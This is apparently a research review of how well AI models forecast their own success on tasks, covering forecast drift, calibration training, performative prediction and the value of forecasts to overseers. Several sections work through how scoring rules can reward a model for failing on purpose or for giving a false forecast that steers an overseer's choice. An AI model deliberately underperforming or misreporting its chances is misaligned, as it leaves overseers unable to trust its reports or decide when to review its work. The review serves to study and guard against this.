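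Passing the drift test doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, since a model that forecasts 90% at every step always passes. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) show in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that, for the test to check accuracy, the series must include the outcome as its last entry. If the series then has no predictable drift, each forecast matches the frequency of the event given all the forecasts so far. Overconfidence also counts as drift in this version, because if the forecasts stay at 90% and half of the attempts succeed, the final revision, from forecast to outcome, averages −40 percentage points.

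The average also has to include attempts that have already finished. Suppose 100 attempts each have a 20% chance of success, and 15 succeed within ten steps. If five of the remaining 85 will succeed, the right forecast for those still running has fallen to about 6%. The forecast for the 15 finished attempts has risen to 100%, so the average over all 100 is still 20% and has not drifted.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models' views about the world. The models reasoned about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model rated how strongly the text favoured one answer at the start and end of the reasoning. The score is the slope of a line that uses the starting rating to predict how much the rating changes, so a positive score means that models tend to move further in the direction they already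 leaned.

He et al. found positive scores across many models and types of question. On questions with known answers, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. But the score is a slope, so it misses any drift that is the same in every case. If every forecast fell by 40 points, the score would be zero.

### Doubt that carries no information

The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied had a drift of nearly that kind. Besides the forecasts before and after the work, the researchers collected estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps in each of the 100 attempts. The agent giving the estimate saw the work so far. Its instructions asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The mean estimates were:

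| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |

Claude's mean estimate fell by 41 percentage points between the first check and the third. Successful attempts dropping out can't explain this, because the checks come at fixed fractions of each attempt. Chance can't explain it either, because if the forecasts had been true probabilities and the tasks independent, the average revision would have had a standard error of at most 5 points. Estimates fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's.

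The doubt did little to distinguish attempts that would fail from those that would succeed. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell a little further for successes (46 points) than for failures (38 points), so a larger drop in confidence was, if anything, a weak sign of success (*p* = 0.04).

Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 at the first check to 0.19 at the second, but this is misleading because the improvement came mainly from its falling average estimate passing close to the true rate of 27%. By the third check the average was 10 points too low. Meanwhile, the AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. An overseer who stopped every attempt once Claude's estimate fell below 30% would probably have stopped many that were about to succeed.

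After the work, the average forecast rose back to 61%. The reviewers at that stage saw the finished patch instead of the record of the work, but that doesn't justify the rise, because reliable forecasts average out to the success rate whatever information they use. All of Claude's averages should have been close to 27%.

Gemini's downward revisions may have been better founded, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the second and third. With only 22 successes, though, the rise could be due to chance, and the size of Gemini's revisions was not significantly related to the outcome (*p* = 0.14).

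Recalibrating the estimates separately at each stage could remove the drift. But nearly all of Claude's estimates at the 75% mark would then be close to 27%, just as Gemini's forecasts from before the work would be close to 22%.

### Confidence that grows with the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found drift in the opposite direction. In its third experiment, models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each one. After every call, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem with its remaining calls. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The instructions said that the experiment was judging the accuracy of the model's estimates, not its success in solving the problems.

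Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, on average, as it worked through a task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. Of the ten models and settings tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. When a model submitted early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps so that quickly finished tasks stayed in the comparison.

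Drift alone does not show which forecast in a series is wrong. GPT-4o's estimates also drifted, but they started too high and fell closer to its success rate. The Sonnet models' estimates started too high as well, then moved further from their success rates.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they went on to fail, which raised their AUROC in the early steps. But their confidence kept rising on the problems they failed, and the AUROC eventually fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models then improved significantly when they reflected on their submitted work.

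Most of the OpenAI models became better at separating successes from failures as they worked. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, AUROC was significantly higher at the end than after the first call. Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

It is unclear why Claude models lost confidence in one study and gained it in the other. The studies used different Claude models, different problems and different ways of asking for the estimates. The Sonnet models judged their own progress in the conversation where they were working, whereas a separate agent, told to look for confusion, judged Opus 4.5's progress. Any of these differences could have changed the direction of the drift.

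### Training a forecast at every step

Those studies relied on prompting, but in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara trained an agent to give better forecasts as it worked. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, acted in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step it chose an action and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

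The main reward for a stated probability *c* was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which is the Brier score subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. *Y* is the outcome of the whole attempt, so even a forecast made at the second step is scored against the final result. The Brier score is strictly proper, so this reward pushes the agent towards stating the true probability at each step, and the series of true probabilities has no drift.

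As well as the Brier reward, the full reward for training on live attempts included a bonus for readable answers and a term to stop the forecasts collapsing to 0 or 1. In two of the four versions, this term was 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), which is highest when the forecast *c* is 50%. Adding it to the Brier reward changes the forecast with the highest expected reward from the true probability *p* to (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 6% chance of success would do best to report about 19%. The other two versions instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the average forecast for the same task.

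Hathidara first trained the model on recordings of the untrained agent, using one attempt per task. The model then gave forecasts at each step of new recordings, with these AUROCs:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But in two of the three environments, the trained model did worse than a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

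Step number predicts success because successful attempts tend to be shorter. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed after 7 steps each, and the other 80 fail after 30. The successful attempts produce 140 forecasts and the failed ones 2,400, and every forecast after step 7 comes from a failed attempt. An agent could get a high AUROC just by lowering its forecast a little at each step.

Training improved the forecasts beyond what step number and output length could explain. After Hathidara removed the part of the forecasts that these two factors could predict, the trained model's AUROCs were still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509 for the untrained model. The WebShop figures are very uncertain because only about 20 of the steps tested belonged to successful attempts.

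The exact form of the reward made little difference to the AUROC. On WebShop, six forms, including one based on absolute error, gave values between 0.82 and 0.88. Absolute error is still a risky choice, because it encourages exaggerated probabilities and the AUROC does not measure that exaggeration.

### Hard tasks, bad attempts and late steps

An agent can give lower forecasts to failures because it recognises a hard task, because it notices that an attempt is going badly, or because it has reached a late step. To separate these, Hathidara calculated four AUROCs from the same forecasts:

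| Comparison | What it compares | What can raise it above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Task difficulty, progress of the attempt, step number |
| Between tasks | The same steps, with each forecast replaced by the average for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within a task | Successes and failures at the same task | Progress of the attempt, step number |
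| Within a task, matched by step | The same step number in successes and failures at the same task | Progress of the attempt |

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of two tasks, all with the same number of steps. It forecasts a 70% chance of success throughout each attempt at the first task and succeeds five times. It forecasts 20% throughout each attempt at the second and succeeds once. Its pooled AUROC is 0.83, and so is its AUROC between tasks. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives the same forecast for attempts that succeed and attempts that fail. The forecasts show which task is harder but don't help anyone decide which attempts at a task to stop.

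Suppose another agent starts every attempt at 50% and lowers its forecast by one point at each step. If failed attempts last longer than successful ones, its AUROC within a task will be above 0.5. Comparing only forecasts made at the same step gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the agent's forecast at a given step is the same in every attempt.

Hathidara used these comparisons on agents trained on live attempts in ALFWorld. Each round of training used six attempts at each of four tasks. The results on new tasks were:

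| Comparison | Untrained | Trained (range over four rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within a task, matched by step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

Over whole attempts, the step number alone matched or beat every trained agent on the pooled comparison. In the first three steps, the step number scored only about 0.5, so it can't explain the pooled gains there. Practice at giving readable answers can't explain them either, since an agent trained only for that reached 0.708.

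The gains seem to come from recognising hard tasks. Hathidara's main test, chosen in advance, was a comparison within tasks over the first three steps. It showed no clear improvement for any of the four rewards, but only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Training mainly made the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. On all 64 tasks checked, the untrained agent's most likely forecast at the first step was 50%. It distinguished between tasks only after seeing the results of its first actions, whereas the trained agents could do so before any feedback.

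Hathidara acknowledges that much of the fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the average forecast dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Constant forecasts at the base rate would have had Brier scores of about 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. ECE was about 0.11 with the two rewards that included a term favouring 50%, compared with 0.05 with the other two, which is consistent with that term pulling low forecasts upward.

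The early forecasts were more useful. About 20% of all early steps belonged to successful attempts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share was 49% before training and 56% to 66% after.

Live training in TextWorld gave some sign that an agent can learn to tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones. The AUROC within a task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but did not rise over whole attempts. A comparison with an agent trained only to give readable answers could not show that the forecast reward had caused the early gains. In WebShop, the live agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few for a useful test. A model twice the size improved slightly on the pooled comparison in ALFWorld, from 0.697 to 0.729, but the improvement could be due to chance.

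The training method may teach the agent more about tasks than about attempts. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the reward pushes the forecasts at every step towards that shared outcome, so the agent learns nothing about how a good attempt differs from a bad one. Hathidara suggests that learning this difference will need training signals that contrast attempts at the same task.

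## Forecasts by a model that controls the outcome

An agent that states its chance of success at every step also chooses those steps, so it can affect whether its forecasts come true. The usual methods for checking forecasts assume that forecasters have no influence over the event, just as weather forecasters have none over the rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring rules, which explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event.

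Self-forecasts can break the assumption that forecasting does not affect the outcome. The acting model may see the forecast and behave to match it. Scoring a model on forecast accuracy may reward it for making its behaviour easy to predict. Training a model to forecast its behaviour may also change that behaviour.

### When the acting model sees the forecast

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome. Suppose the acting model receives a forecast *p* of its own success, and let *f*(*p*) be the success rate that follows. The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means that *p* is a fixed point of *f*.

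There can be more than one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example,

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. A forecaster who always said 90% in such cases would have a perfect reliability diagram, and so would one who always said 10%.

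In other cases, no forecast can be accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which forecasting an outbreak with a probability above 50% leads to restrictions that prevent it, while any lower forecast leads to no restrictions and an outbreak. An AI model could behave similarly if it stood firm against a user after reading that it would probably give way, but gave way after reading that it probably wouldn't. Such cases require a sudden jump in behaviour, because at least one accurate forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast have only small effects.

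Even when there is exactly one accurate forecast, a proper score may favour a different one. Suppose a model that sees a forecast *p* succeeds at a rate of 0.16 + 0.2*p*, so each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast adds 2 points to its success rate. The only accurate forecast is 20%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model forecasts 10% instead, it succeeds 18% of the time, and its expected loss is

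(0.10 − 0.18)² + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.154.

The lower forecast is wrong by 8 points but scores better, because it makes failure more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly when it is certain of an outcome. For yes-or-no events, they can design scores that make the error as small as they like. But these scores weight accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would make them impractical for training a model or paying a person. For events with three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

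Proper scores also reward some accurate forecasts more than others. In the bank example, the expected Brier loss is 0.24 for a forecast of 60%, but 0.09 for 10% or 90%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore try to make the run unlikely or very likely.

### The reward for being predictable

A model can have the same incentive even if the forecast stays hidden while it works. Suppose it can choose its success rate *p* on a type of task, for example by deciding how often to make a real attempt, and always reports that rate honestly. Its expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, so a model that deliberately fails every task and forecasts that it will fail gets a perfect score.

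Rewarding success as well can correct this, but only if the reward is large enough. If each success earns *w* and we subtract the Brier loss from 1 so that higher is better, the expected total is

*wp* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is *w* − 1 + 2*p*, so a small improvement in the success rate increases the curve's value only when *p* is above (1 − *w*)/2.

| Success rate | Total with no reward for success | Total with *w* = 0.5 | Total with *w* = 1 |
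|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

With *w* = 0.5, the total falls until the success rate reaches 25%, then rises. Training usually makes small changes, so it could push a model that succeeds 10% of the time towards never succeeding.

Certain success still gives the highest total, but a model may not be able to achieve it. If its highest possible success rate is *m*, doing its best scores higher than certain failure only if *m* is above 1 − *w*. With *w* = 0.5, the threshold is 50%, and the best of the three coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested solved only 35% of its tasks. With *w* = 1, the total is 1 + *p*², so any increase in the success rate raises it.

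The logarithmic score is harder to correct. Under it, the model gains from a small improvement only when *p* is above 1/(1 + e^*w*). This threshold is 27% when *w* = 1, and it stays above zero however large the reward for success.

These calculations matter only if the reward shapes what the model does as well as what it says. Hathidara's household agent completed tasks as often after training on a reward of this general kind as it did before, so there is no sign that it learned to fail on purpose. The danger may be greater for conduct such as refusing a request or giving way to a user, because a model can often choose whether to do these things, and it would be as predictable if it always gave way as if it never did.

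### Scores without that incentive

One remedy is to stop the forecaster from gaining by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast that best fits them, then repeating this with the probabilities that the new forecast produces. In the earlier example with a single accurate forecast, a first forecast of 60% leads to a success rate of 28%. A second forecast of 28% leads to 21.6%, a third of 21.6% leads to 20.3%, and the forecasts converge to 20%.

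In the bank example, a series of forecasts that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. The forecaster still influences the outcome, but the starting point determines which accurate forecast it reaches, so it has no incentive to steer towards a particular one.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability that follows from it. A single outcome does not reveal that probability, but AI models, unlike the weather, can often repeat the same task. If a model makes two independent attempts after a forecast *p*, with outcomes *x*₁ and *x*₂, we can use the loss

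(*p* − *x*₁)(*p* − *x*₂).

If the forecast is *p* and the true success rate is *q*, this loss averages (*p* − *q*)². For a forecast of 60%, the loss is 0.16 after two successes, −0.24 after one success and one failure, and 0.36 after two failures. If the true rate is also 60%, the average loss is zero. An honest forecast of 60% therefore scores as well on average as an honest forecast of certain failure, and any reward for success makes improvement worthwhile. The drawback is that the loss from a single pair of attempts is noisy, so it reveals little about the forecast's accuracy.

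Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would give one probability of an outbreak with restrictions and another without them. An overseer could ask a model how likely it is to misuse a tool if nobody intervenes. The answer then doesn't depend on how people respond to the forecast, provided the forecast affects the outcome only by prompting an intervention.

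Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can still reward false forecasts here, because the forecaster may influence which condition occurs. Suppose an overseer asks a model for its chance of success under two plans and picks the plan with the higher forecast. The true chances are 60% for plan A and 5% for plan B. Honest forecasts lead to plan A and an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the model instead claims 0% for plan A, the overseer picks plan B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.05. The overseer never tries plan A, so doesn't discover that its forecast was false.

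Boeken and colleagues show that a reward combining the decision-maker's benefit with a suitably scaled proper score can solve this problem. The benefit gives the forecaster a reason to help the decision-maker choose well, and the proper score rewards accuracy about the chosen plan. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward forecasters for manipulating events. In Chan's model, which includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes this incentive.

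### Training that changes the behaviour

Training can change the behaviour that a model is learning to forecast, even when nothing rewards predictability. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions. Each training example contained a few questions of one kind, and the model had to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer yes to. The model learned to give its own measured rate.

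The test used 40 categories of question that the researchers had left out of training. It concerned each model's tendency to say yes whatever the question, which they measured as a gap. If a model endorses a behaviour 80% of the time when that means answering yes, and 50% of the time when it means answering no, the gap is 0.30. The correlations between forecast and measured gaps were:

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Change in the gap |
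|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at forecasting themselves, but Llama's gap also shifted by 27 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama was partly describing its old behaviour. The correlations show this more clearly for Qwen, whose forecasts fitted its old behaviour better than its new one. Llama's forecasts fitted its new behaviour better, although a correlation would not show whether they were all too high or too low.

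Training also made some behaviour easier for others to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts of its own demographic bias and its measured bias rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average bias and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, even though that average uses no answers from Gemma. Gemma had become more typical, so only about 0.29 of the improvement could reflect its knowledge of itself. For Llama, typicality accounted for 0.13 of a rise of 0.22. When the researchers instead trained Llama with Binder and colleagues' method, typicality accounted for essentially all of the improvement.

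Zeng and colleagues found less reason to worry about changing behaviour. They usually measured a model's behaviour once, before training, and used those results as the correct answers throughout. To check this shortcut, they also tried remeasuring the behaviour at intervals and updating the answers.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to forecast whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, using examples that included its actual responses with and without the edit. The AUROC was 0.731 when the examples kept the model's original responses, and between 0.718 and 0.725 when they were updated during training. Updating also made training 25% to 60% slower. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model's responses had changed too little after about 250 training steps for new measurements to help.

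The results for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. The AUROC was 0.700 with the original answers, but between 0.506 and 0.665 in six versions that used updated answers. If the model's behaviour had hardly changed, updating the answers should have made little difference. Noise in the new measurements or the training runs might explain the drop, but the result is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

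The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Blandfort and Pawar measured the change in behaviour, while Zeng and colleagues mainly inferred that it was small from the fact that updating the answers did not help. Training a model to state how often it says yes may also change that frequency more than training it to forecast the effects of edits changes its answers. Evaluators can avoid the problem by measuring a trained model's behaviour again before scoring its forecasts, as Zeng and colleagues do in their benchmark.

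### Sealed and visible forecasts

An experiment can measure how far a model conforms to a forecast that it sees. The researchers would first ask the model for forecasts in a separate conversation. They would then randomly assign tasks to groups in which the acting model sees no forecast, its real forecast, or an altered one. In an invented example where every real forecast is 70%, the results might be:

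| Forecast shown to the acting model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the forecast stays sealed) | 50% |
| The real forecast, 70% | 60% |
| An altered forecast, 30% | 40% |

The sealed forecasts are too high by 20 percentage points, but the visible ones by only 10. An evaluator who tested only visible forecasts would overestimate how well the model could predict its own ability. The altered forecasts confirm the explanation. Tasks received their numbers at random, so apart from noise, only the number can have caused the difference between 60% and 40%.

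The altered forecasts also reduce the number of tasks the experiment needs. With one attempt per task and a 5% significance test, detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% probability takes nearly 400 tasks in each group, while detecting a difference between 40% and 60% takes fewer than 100. Researchers who do not want to deceive the model could ask it for several forecasts of each task and show it one at random, though the forecasts might then differ too little to have much effect.

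Some results hint at conformity. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, models' statements about giving way to social pressure predicted their behaviour in the same conversation but not in separate ones. However, the researchers did not randomly vary the models' earlier statements, so something else in the shared conversation could have caused the difference.

How far a model conforms to its own forecast probably depends on what the forecast is about. A model can choose to refuse a request or to stop trying on a hard problem, but it can't solve the problem just by choosing to. For difficult tasks, a low forecast of success may therefore affect the outcome more than a high one, and researchers should test both.

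### Forecasting a choice while making it

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can forecast its choice while still deciding what to do. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that nobody can coherently do both at once. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, by Rabinowicz, examines the main argument for this view, which treats a probability as the rate at which someone is willing to bet.

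In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek considers a choice between red and white wine with dinner. Suppose you slightly prefer white, but would switch to red for 50 cents. Someone offers you a $9 ticket that pays $10 if you choose red. You should buy it and order red, because the $1 profit outweighs your preference for white. If the ticket paid out on white instead, you should buy it and order white.

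Paying $9 for a bet that returns $10 normally implies that you think you have at least a 90% chance of winning. But if you are choosing between red and white, you could be willing to pay $9 for a bet on either, because you can make that bet win, and the two choices can't both be 90% likely. Your willingness to bet reflects the profit available from each choice, not how likely you think you are to make it. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn conclude that it makes no sense for an agent to assign probabilities to its own options, and add that such probabilities would be useless for making the choice.

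Rabinowicz finds these arguments unconvincing, and Hájek rejects them. One reply is that the bet changes what it is supposed to measure, but this does not show that there was nothing to measure. Someone who has ordered white wine at 95 of the last 100 dinners can expect to order it again while still considering the red. That expectation can be useful, for example in deciding which bottle to chill.

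*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the weaker claim that an observer with full information may sometimes be unable to predict the action of an agent that is free to choose, even when the agent's decision procedure is deterministic. An agent that learns of every prediction and does the opposite would be one example.

If a model can profit by betting on its own failure and then failing, its bets are a poor guide to what it expected. Researchers can avoid this by having one run of the model place the bet and a separate run, which is not shown the bet, do the task. Levi's objection does not apply to the first run, because that run is not deciding what to do. The objection applies when an agent forecasts and acts in the same run, but evaluators can still compare its forecasts with the outcomes.

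### Forecasts and promises

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting what you will do, which rests on evidence about what is likely, from deciding what to do, which rests on reasons for acting. In its example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. If you believe them, you predict that you will go, but you have not decided to.

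A model's statement "I will not delete files without asking" could be a prediction or a promise. A prediction is good if it matches what the model would have done anyway, so a model that changes its behaviour to match spoils the test. If the statement is a promise, it is meant to guide the model's behaviour and is good if the model keeps it. A model that would otherwise have deleted the files without asking, but asks first because of the statement, has done what the user wanted.

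Matching its behaviour to its own forecast is useful only when the model has forecast good behaviour. A model that predicts it will give in to 40% of improper requests, and then does so to make the forecast correct, is still behaving badly. A model that keeps its promises may also be unable to forecast its behaviour in situations where it has promised nothing.

Evaluators can ask a model for a promise and a forecast separately. For example, the model could promise to ask before deleting files, and forecast how often it will keep that promise. Evaluators could then show the acting model the promise but not the forecast. If the forecast is 90% and the model asks in 97% of cases, the forecast was 7 percentage points too low, and the model broke its promise in 3% of cases.

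## What self-forecasts are worth to an overseer

An overseer who knows that a model asks before deleting files in 97% of cases still has to decide whether to check its work. Murphy's third kind of goodness in a forecast is value, which a forecast has when it improves decisions like this one. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". Even an accurate forecast has no value if it would not change what anyone does.

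### When a review pays

Meteorologists often measure the value of forecasts with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. The model usually describes someone who can pay to protect against bad weather, for example by gritting a road before ice forms.

An engineer who hands tasks to a coding agent has a similar choice. Suppose a human review costs *C* and catches any failure, while an unreviewed failure costs *L*. If a task fails with probability *q*, skipping the review costs *qL* on average, so a review is worthwhile if *q* is greater than *C*/*L*.

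In the 100-task example, the model failed at 24 of the 60 tasks where it forecast a 90% chance of success, and at 32 of the 40 where it forecast 50%. If an unreviewed failure costs $10, the engineer's total costs are:

| Policy | Review costs $6 | Review costs $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Review every task | $600 | $300 |
| Review nothing | $560 | $560 |
| Review the 40 doubtful tasks | $480 | $360 |
| Review only the 56 failures (perfect forecasts) | $336 | $168 |

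Relative value compares the saving from the real forecasts with the saving from perfect ones:

value = (*E*_base − *E*_forecast) / (*E*_base − *E*_perfect).

*E*_base is the cost without forecasts, when the engineer reviews either everything or nothing, whichever costs less. *E*_forecast is the cost when the engineer follows the forecasts, and *E*_perfect is the cost with perfect forecasts. The value is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that save nothing.

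A $6 review is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 60%. Taken at face value, the model's forecasts imply failure chances of 10% and 50%, so the engineer reviews nothing and the forecasts have a value of 0. Recalibration raises these chances to 40% and 80%, so the engineer reviews the 40 doubtful tasks and saves $80 of a possible $224, which gives a value of 0.36.

A $3 review is worth paying for if the chance of failure is above 30%. Taking the forecasts at face value, the engineer again reviews only the 40 doubtful tasks. This costs $60 more than reviewing everything, so the forecasts' value is −60/132, or −0.45. In such cases, Palmer and Richardson advise ignoring the forecasts and deciding from the base rate.

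Other review costs give different results:

| Cost of a review | Value at face value | Value after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | −1.36 | 0 |
| $3.00 | −0.45 | 0 |
| $4.50 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| $6.00 | 0 | +0.36 |
| $9.00 | 0 | 0 |

The recalibrated forecasts help only if a review costs between $4 and $8, because every task is worth reviewing below that range and none is above it. At $4.50, the overconfidence does no harm because the stated and recalibrated forecasts lead to the same decisions. Like the recalibrated Brier score, the recalibrated values are probably somewhat optimistic.

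### Why quality and value can part

The model's stated forecasts have a worse Brier score on these tasks than a constant forecast of 44%, but they are worth more to the engineer when a review costs $4.50. With the constant forecast, the engineer reviews everything, so its value is 0, while the stated forecasts have a value of 0.15. Murphy warned that value may not always rise with quality if we reduce quality to a single measure.

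Richardson shows that value depends on two separate measures of quality, the share of failures reviewed and the share of successes reviewed unnecessarily. With the recalibrated forecasts, the engineer reviews 32 of 56 failures (57%) and 8 of 44 successes (18%). Value also depends on the base rate and on *C*/*L*, so no single score can measure what forecasts are worth to every user.

The value is highest when *C*/*L* equals the base rate of failure, and it then equals the first share minus the second. Peirce calculated this difference for Finley's tornado forecasts. For the 100 tasks, the highest value is 0.39, which an engineer would get if a review cost $5.60.

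If many users have the same potential loss and their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier skill score against the base rate equals their total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. For the 100 tasks, the forecasts taken at face value have a skill of −0.21, so these users would lose money overall by relying on them. After recalibration, the skill is +0.16, so they would achieve 16% of the possible saving.

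Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly. Richardson lists estimated ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For such users, Brier skill can be a poor guide to how useful a forecast is. One set of five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill of only 0.06. Users with suitably low ratios could still get about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Forecasts of rare misconduct might similarly have low skill and still be worth using.

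For overseers of AI agents, a short review may often cost much less than the failure it can prevent. If the agent also fails often, the sensible default is to review everything, and forecasts save money only by identifying tasks that are safe to skip. When a review costs a twentieth as much as a failure, those are tasks with more than a 95% chance of success.

Overconfidence is especially harmful here. Gemini 3 Pro solved only 22% of its coding tasks, so an engineer who trusted its 99% forecasts and skipped every review would lose 0.78*L* per task, nearly 16 times the 0.05*L* for reviewing everything.

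A model should give a probability even when the decision is yes or no, because the threshold for acting differs between users. Richardson compared yes-or-no rain forecasts from a European weather model with probabilities calculated from many runs of the same model. The yes-or-no forecasts were worth nothing to users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probabilities were worth more to all users if they chose thresholds to suit their own costs.

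The cost-loss model assumes that users care only about their average expense, but an overseer might pay extra to avoid a single disaster. It also assumes that reviews catch every failure. If a review catches only a share *r* of failures, it is worth its cost when the chance of failure is above *C*/(*rL*). For a $3 review that catches half of the failures, the threshold rises from 30% to 60%. The recalibrated forecasts then become useful, because only the 40 doubtful tasks are worth reviewing.

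The cost-loss model also assumes that users know how good the forecasts are. *What is the true value of forecasts?* examines users who learn this by trial and error, and finds that they get less value than the standard calculation predicts. The shortfall is greatest for moderately skilful forecasts and intermediate cost-loss ratios. Similarly, an engineer who has to learn from failures that an AI model is overconfident will suffer some losses before adjusting.

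### What models gain from their own forecasts

A model can also use its own forecasts to decide which tasks to attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* measured how good such forecasts are, then tested whether models could benefit from them.

In the first experiment, on the 1,140 short Python tasks, the prompt included an instruction not to solve the problem and a warning that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model was still overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve.

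More capable Claude models were less overconfident, and their AUROC seemed to improve, but the Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. A model's general ability therefore didn't reliably indicate how good its forecasts were.

The second experiment used the series of nine contracts with stakes of $1 each way. For most models, the researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half of all the contracts were solvable.

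Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn $0.50 per contract. Dividing a model's average profit by $0.50 gives its relative value. The choice of tasks also means that a model could succeed by recognising which tasks were easy or hard for all the models, without knowing anything distinctive about itself.

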